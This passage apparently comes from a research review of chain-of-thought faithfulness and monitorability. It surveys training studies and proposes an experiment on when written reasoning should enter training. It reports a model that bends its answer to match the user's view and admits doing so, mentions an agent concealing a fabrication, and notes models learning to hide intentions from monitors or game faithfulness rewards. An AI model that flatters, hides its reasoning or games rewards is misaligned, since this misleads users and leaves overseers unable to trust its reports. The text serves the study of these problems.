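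Very small models are a convenient place to test whether thoughts must be present from the start of training to become faithful. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on an invented set of facts. In one task, a network has to name the tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe. It first writes their heights, say 65, 72 and 68, and then answers "Bob". Other tasks involve sorting people, following a chain of relations, or finding the one person who meets several conditions.

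The networks learned everyone's height but practised these tasks with only nine-tenths of the people. The test used the rest. On sorting three people, a network that wrote out the heights scored 92 per cent and one that answered directly scored 18 per cent. Written steps clearly helped, but the researchers also wanted to know whether a correct answer came with correct steps. They measured

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{answer correct}) - P(\text{steps and answer both correct})$$

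A network that writes 60 for Bob's height and still answers "Bob" adds to this gap.

The gap was close to zero at first, because the network could do neither part. It then opened as the network began to get answers right with missing or contradictory steps, and closed again late in training. On harder tasks it was wider and took longer to close. The network could often recall the individual heights before it could answer reliably, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Pengmei and colleagues suggest that the network finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps. (Part of the gap in the sorting task may come from the scoring, since a partly correct order earned partial credit as an answer but not as a full sequence.)

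This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument for including written thoughts early in training. The networks trained on the steps from the beginning, but their answers still improved before their steps did, and the two agreed only after long training. By Pengmei and colleagues' figures, the networks saw each example more than a hundred times, whereas a large language model sees most of its pre-training documents once or a few times. A developer who stopped too early could end up with a model that had always trained on written thoughts and still often ignored them.

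One of Wang, Alazali and Zhong's small networks instead stopped relying on its written step, probably because some steps in its training data were wrong. In this experiment, by contrast, the steps were always correct.

Even when the gap closes, the steps may not produce the answer. Pengmei and colleagues used causal tracing, a method for finding which tokens' internal activity an answer depends on. For chains of relations, they found that the answer depended on tokens in a clear sequence. For comparing and sorting, networks that wrote out their steps showed no clear dependence on any particular token. The steps may still have had an effect, because the answer may have depended on several tokens at once, but this result is a reason not to treat agreement between the steps and the answer as proof that the steps caused it.

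### Training for faithfulness directly

The most direct approach is to reward faithfulness itself. Yu and colleagues added their measure of causal importance to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. The reasoning became more causally important and more sufficient, while accuracy stayed similar. The method needed no expert explanations. Rewarding sufficiency had much the same effect. A model might earn that reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question. A model could also raise its causal importance score by answering badly whenever someone cuts its reasoning short.

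Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, focus on what the reasoning discloses. Their idea is that if an explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. In the version with hints, training works like this:

1. The model answers a question with a hint, and again without it.
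2. A second model reads the reasoning from the attempt with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads to a correct prediction.
4. Training makes the helpful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The model gets no credit for citing a hint as an influence when it did not affect the answer, since this would also mislead the reader. Hase and Potts report the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which is the square root of the score Xiong and colleagues use. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training gpt-oss-120b on 1,000 examples raised the share of real influences the reader detected from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent.

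On six kinds of hint that had not appeared in training, the model trained on rewritten reasoning scored 81 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for one trained with RL alone on the same reward. Both models had been trained, so the difference shows the advantage of rewriting over RL, not the total effect of training. Training raised a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on unfamiliar hints from 35 to 70 per cent, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 35 to 61. Rewriting was also about five times faster than RL and didn't make the reasoning longer.

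In one example, a woman ate the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. The user asked whether this was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that the matter was minor and answered "no", without mentioning the user's opinion as an influence. After training, it said that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes". It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

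The model flatters as much as before, but it now admits it. Hase and Potts intend this, because their reward doesn't depend on whether an influence is a good one. Such training might get the clinical trial agent to admit that it is keeping quiet because of Friday's deadline, but wouldn't make it report the fabrication. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the admission helps produce the answer.

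The method barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose from 53 to 57 per cent, while the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72 per cent. When Hase and Potts replaced the hints with more general changes, such as asking the same question about different things, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training on one kind of change did not transfer to the other.

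*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes an RL reward that also depends on whether the model discloses its reliance on a planted influence. A judge given only the answer checks whether it matches the outcome the influence favours. In a separate call, the same judge is given only the reasoning and checks whether it openly cites the influence and commits to that outcome. The reward uses both judgments.

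Training a model on the content of its reasoning can backfire. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that if developers penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to hide them and continue misbehaving. Rewarding accurate disclosure is safer in principle, because the model is rewarded for true admissions even when they are unflattering. But the developer still has to know what actually influenced the model's answer, which is much harder in ordinary use than in a test where the developer supplies a hint.

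These results weaken the claim that faithfulness has to start in pre-training. Training on about a thousand questions was enough to make large, finished models disclose several kinds of influence much more often. But neither Hase and Potts nor Yu and colleagues compared late training with the same training at an earlier stage, so early training might still produce faithfulness that is broader or harder to remove.

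### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here measured faithfulness while varying only the stage at which a model first saw written thoughts. Minder and colleagues came closest on timing by moving the same reflections from pre-training to mid-training, but they measured values. Pengmei and colleagues compared networks that always had written steps with networks that never did. Work on RLP and similar methods put thoughts into earlier training but mostly measured accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how monitorability scales with pre-training and RL, but it does not test the effect of adding thoughts to pre-training.

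The experiment wouldn't need much compute. Pengmei and colleagues ran theirs on a single machine with eight processors. One network could train on written steps from the beginning, and another could train on answers alone before training on the same number of written steps. Both would then go through identical RL. The experimenter would also need to control for how recently each network trained on written steps and for the size of the parameter updates, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

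To test whether a network relies on its written steps, the experimenter would change one and see whether the answer changes. For example, changing Bob's height from 72 to 60 should make a network that relies on the steps name Chloe. The most revealing tasks would be ones that both networks can solve without writing anything. If early training creates a lasting habit, the network that always had written steps should keep using them on these tasks, even after RL that rewards only the answer. If the training objective determines whether networks use the steps, both should learn to ignore them on easy tasks and rely on them on hard ones.
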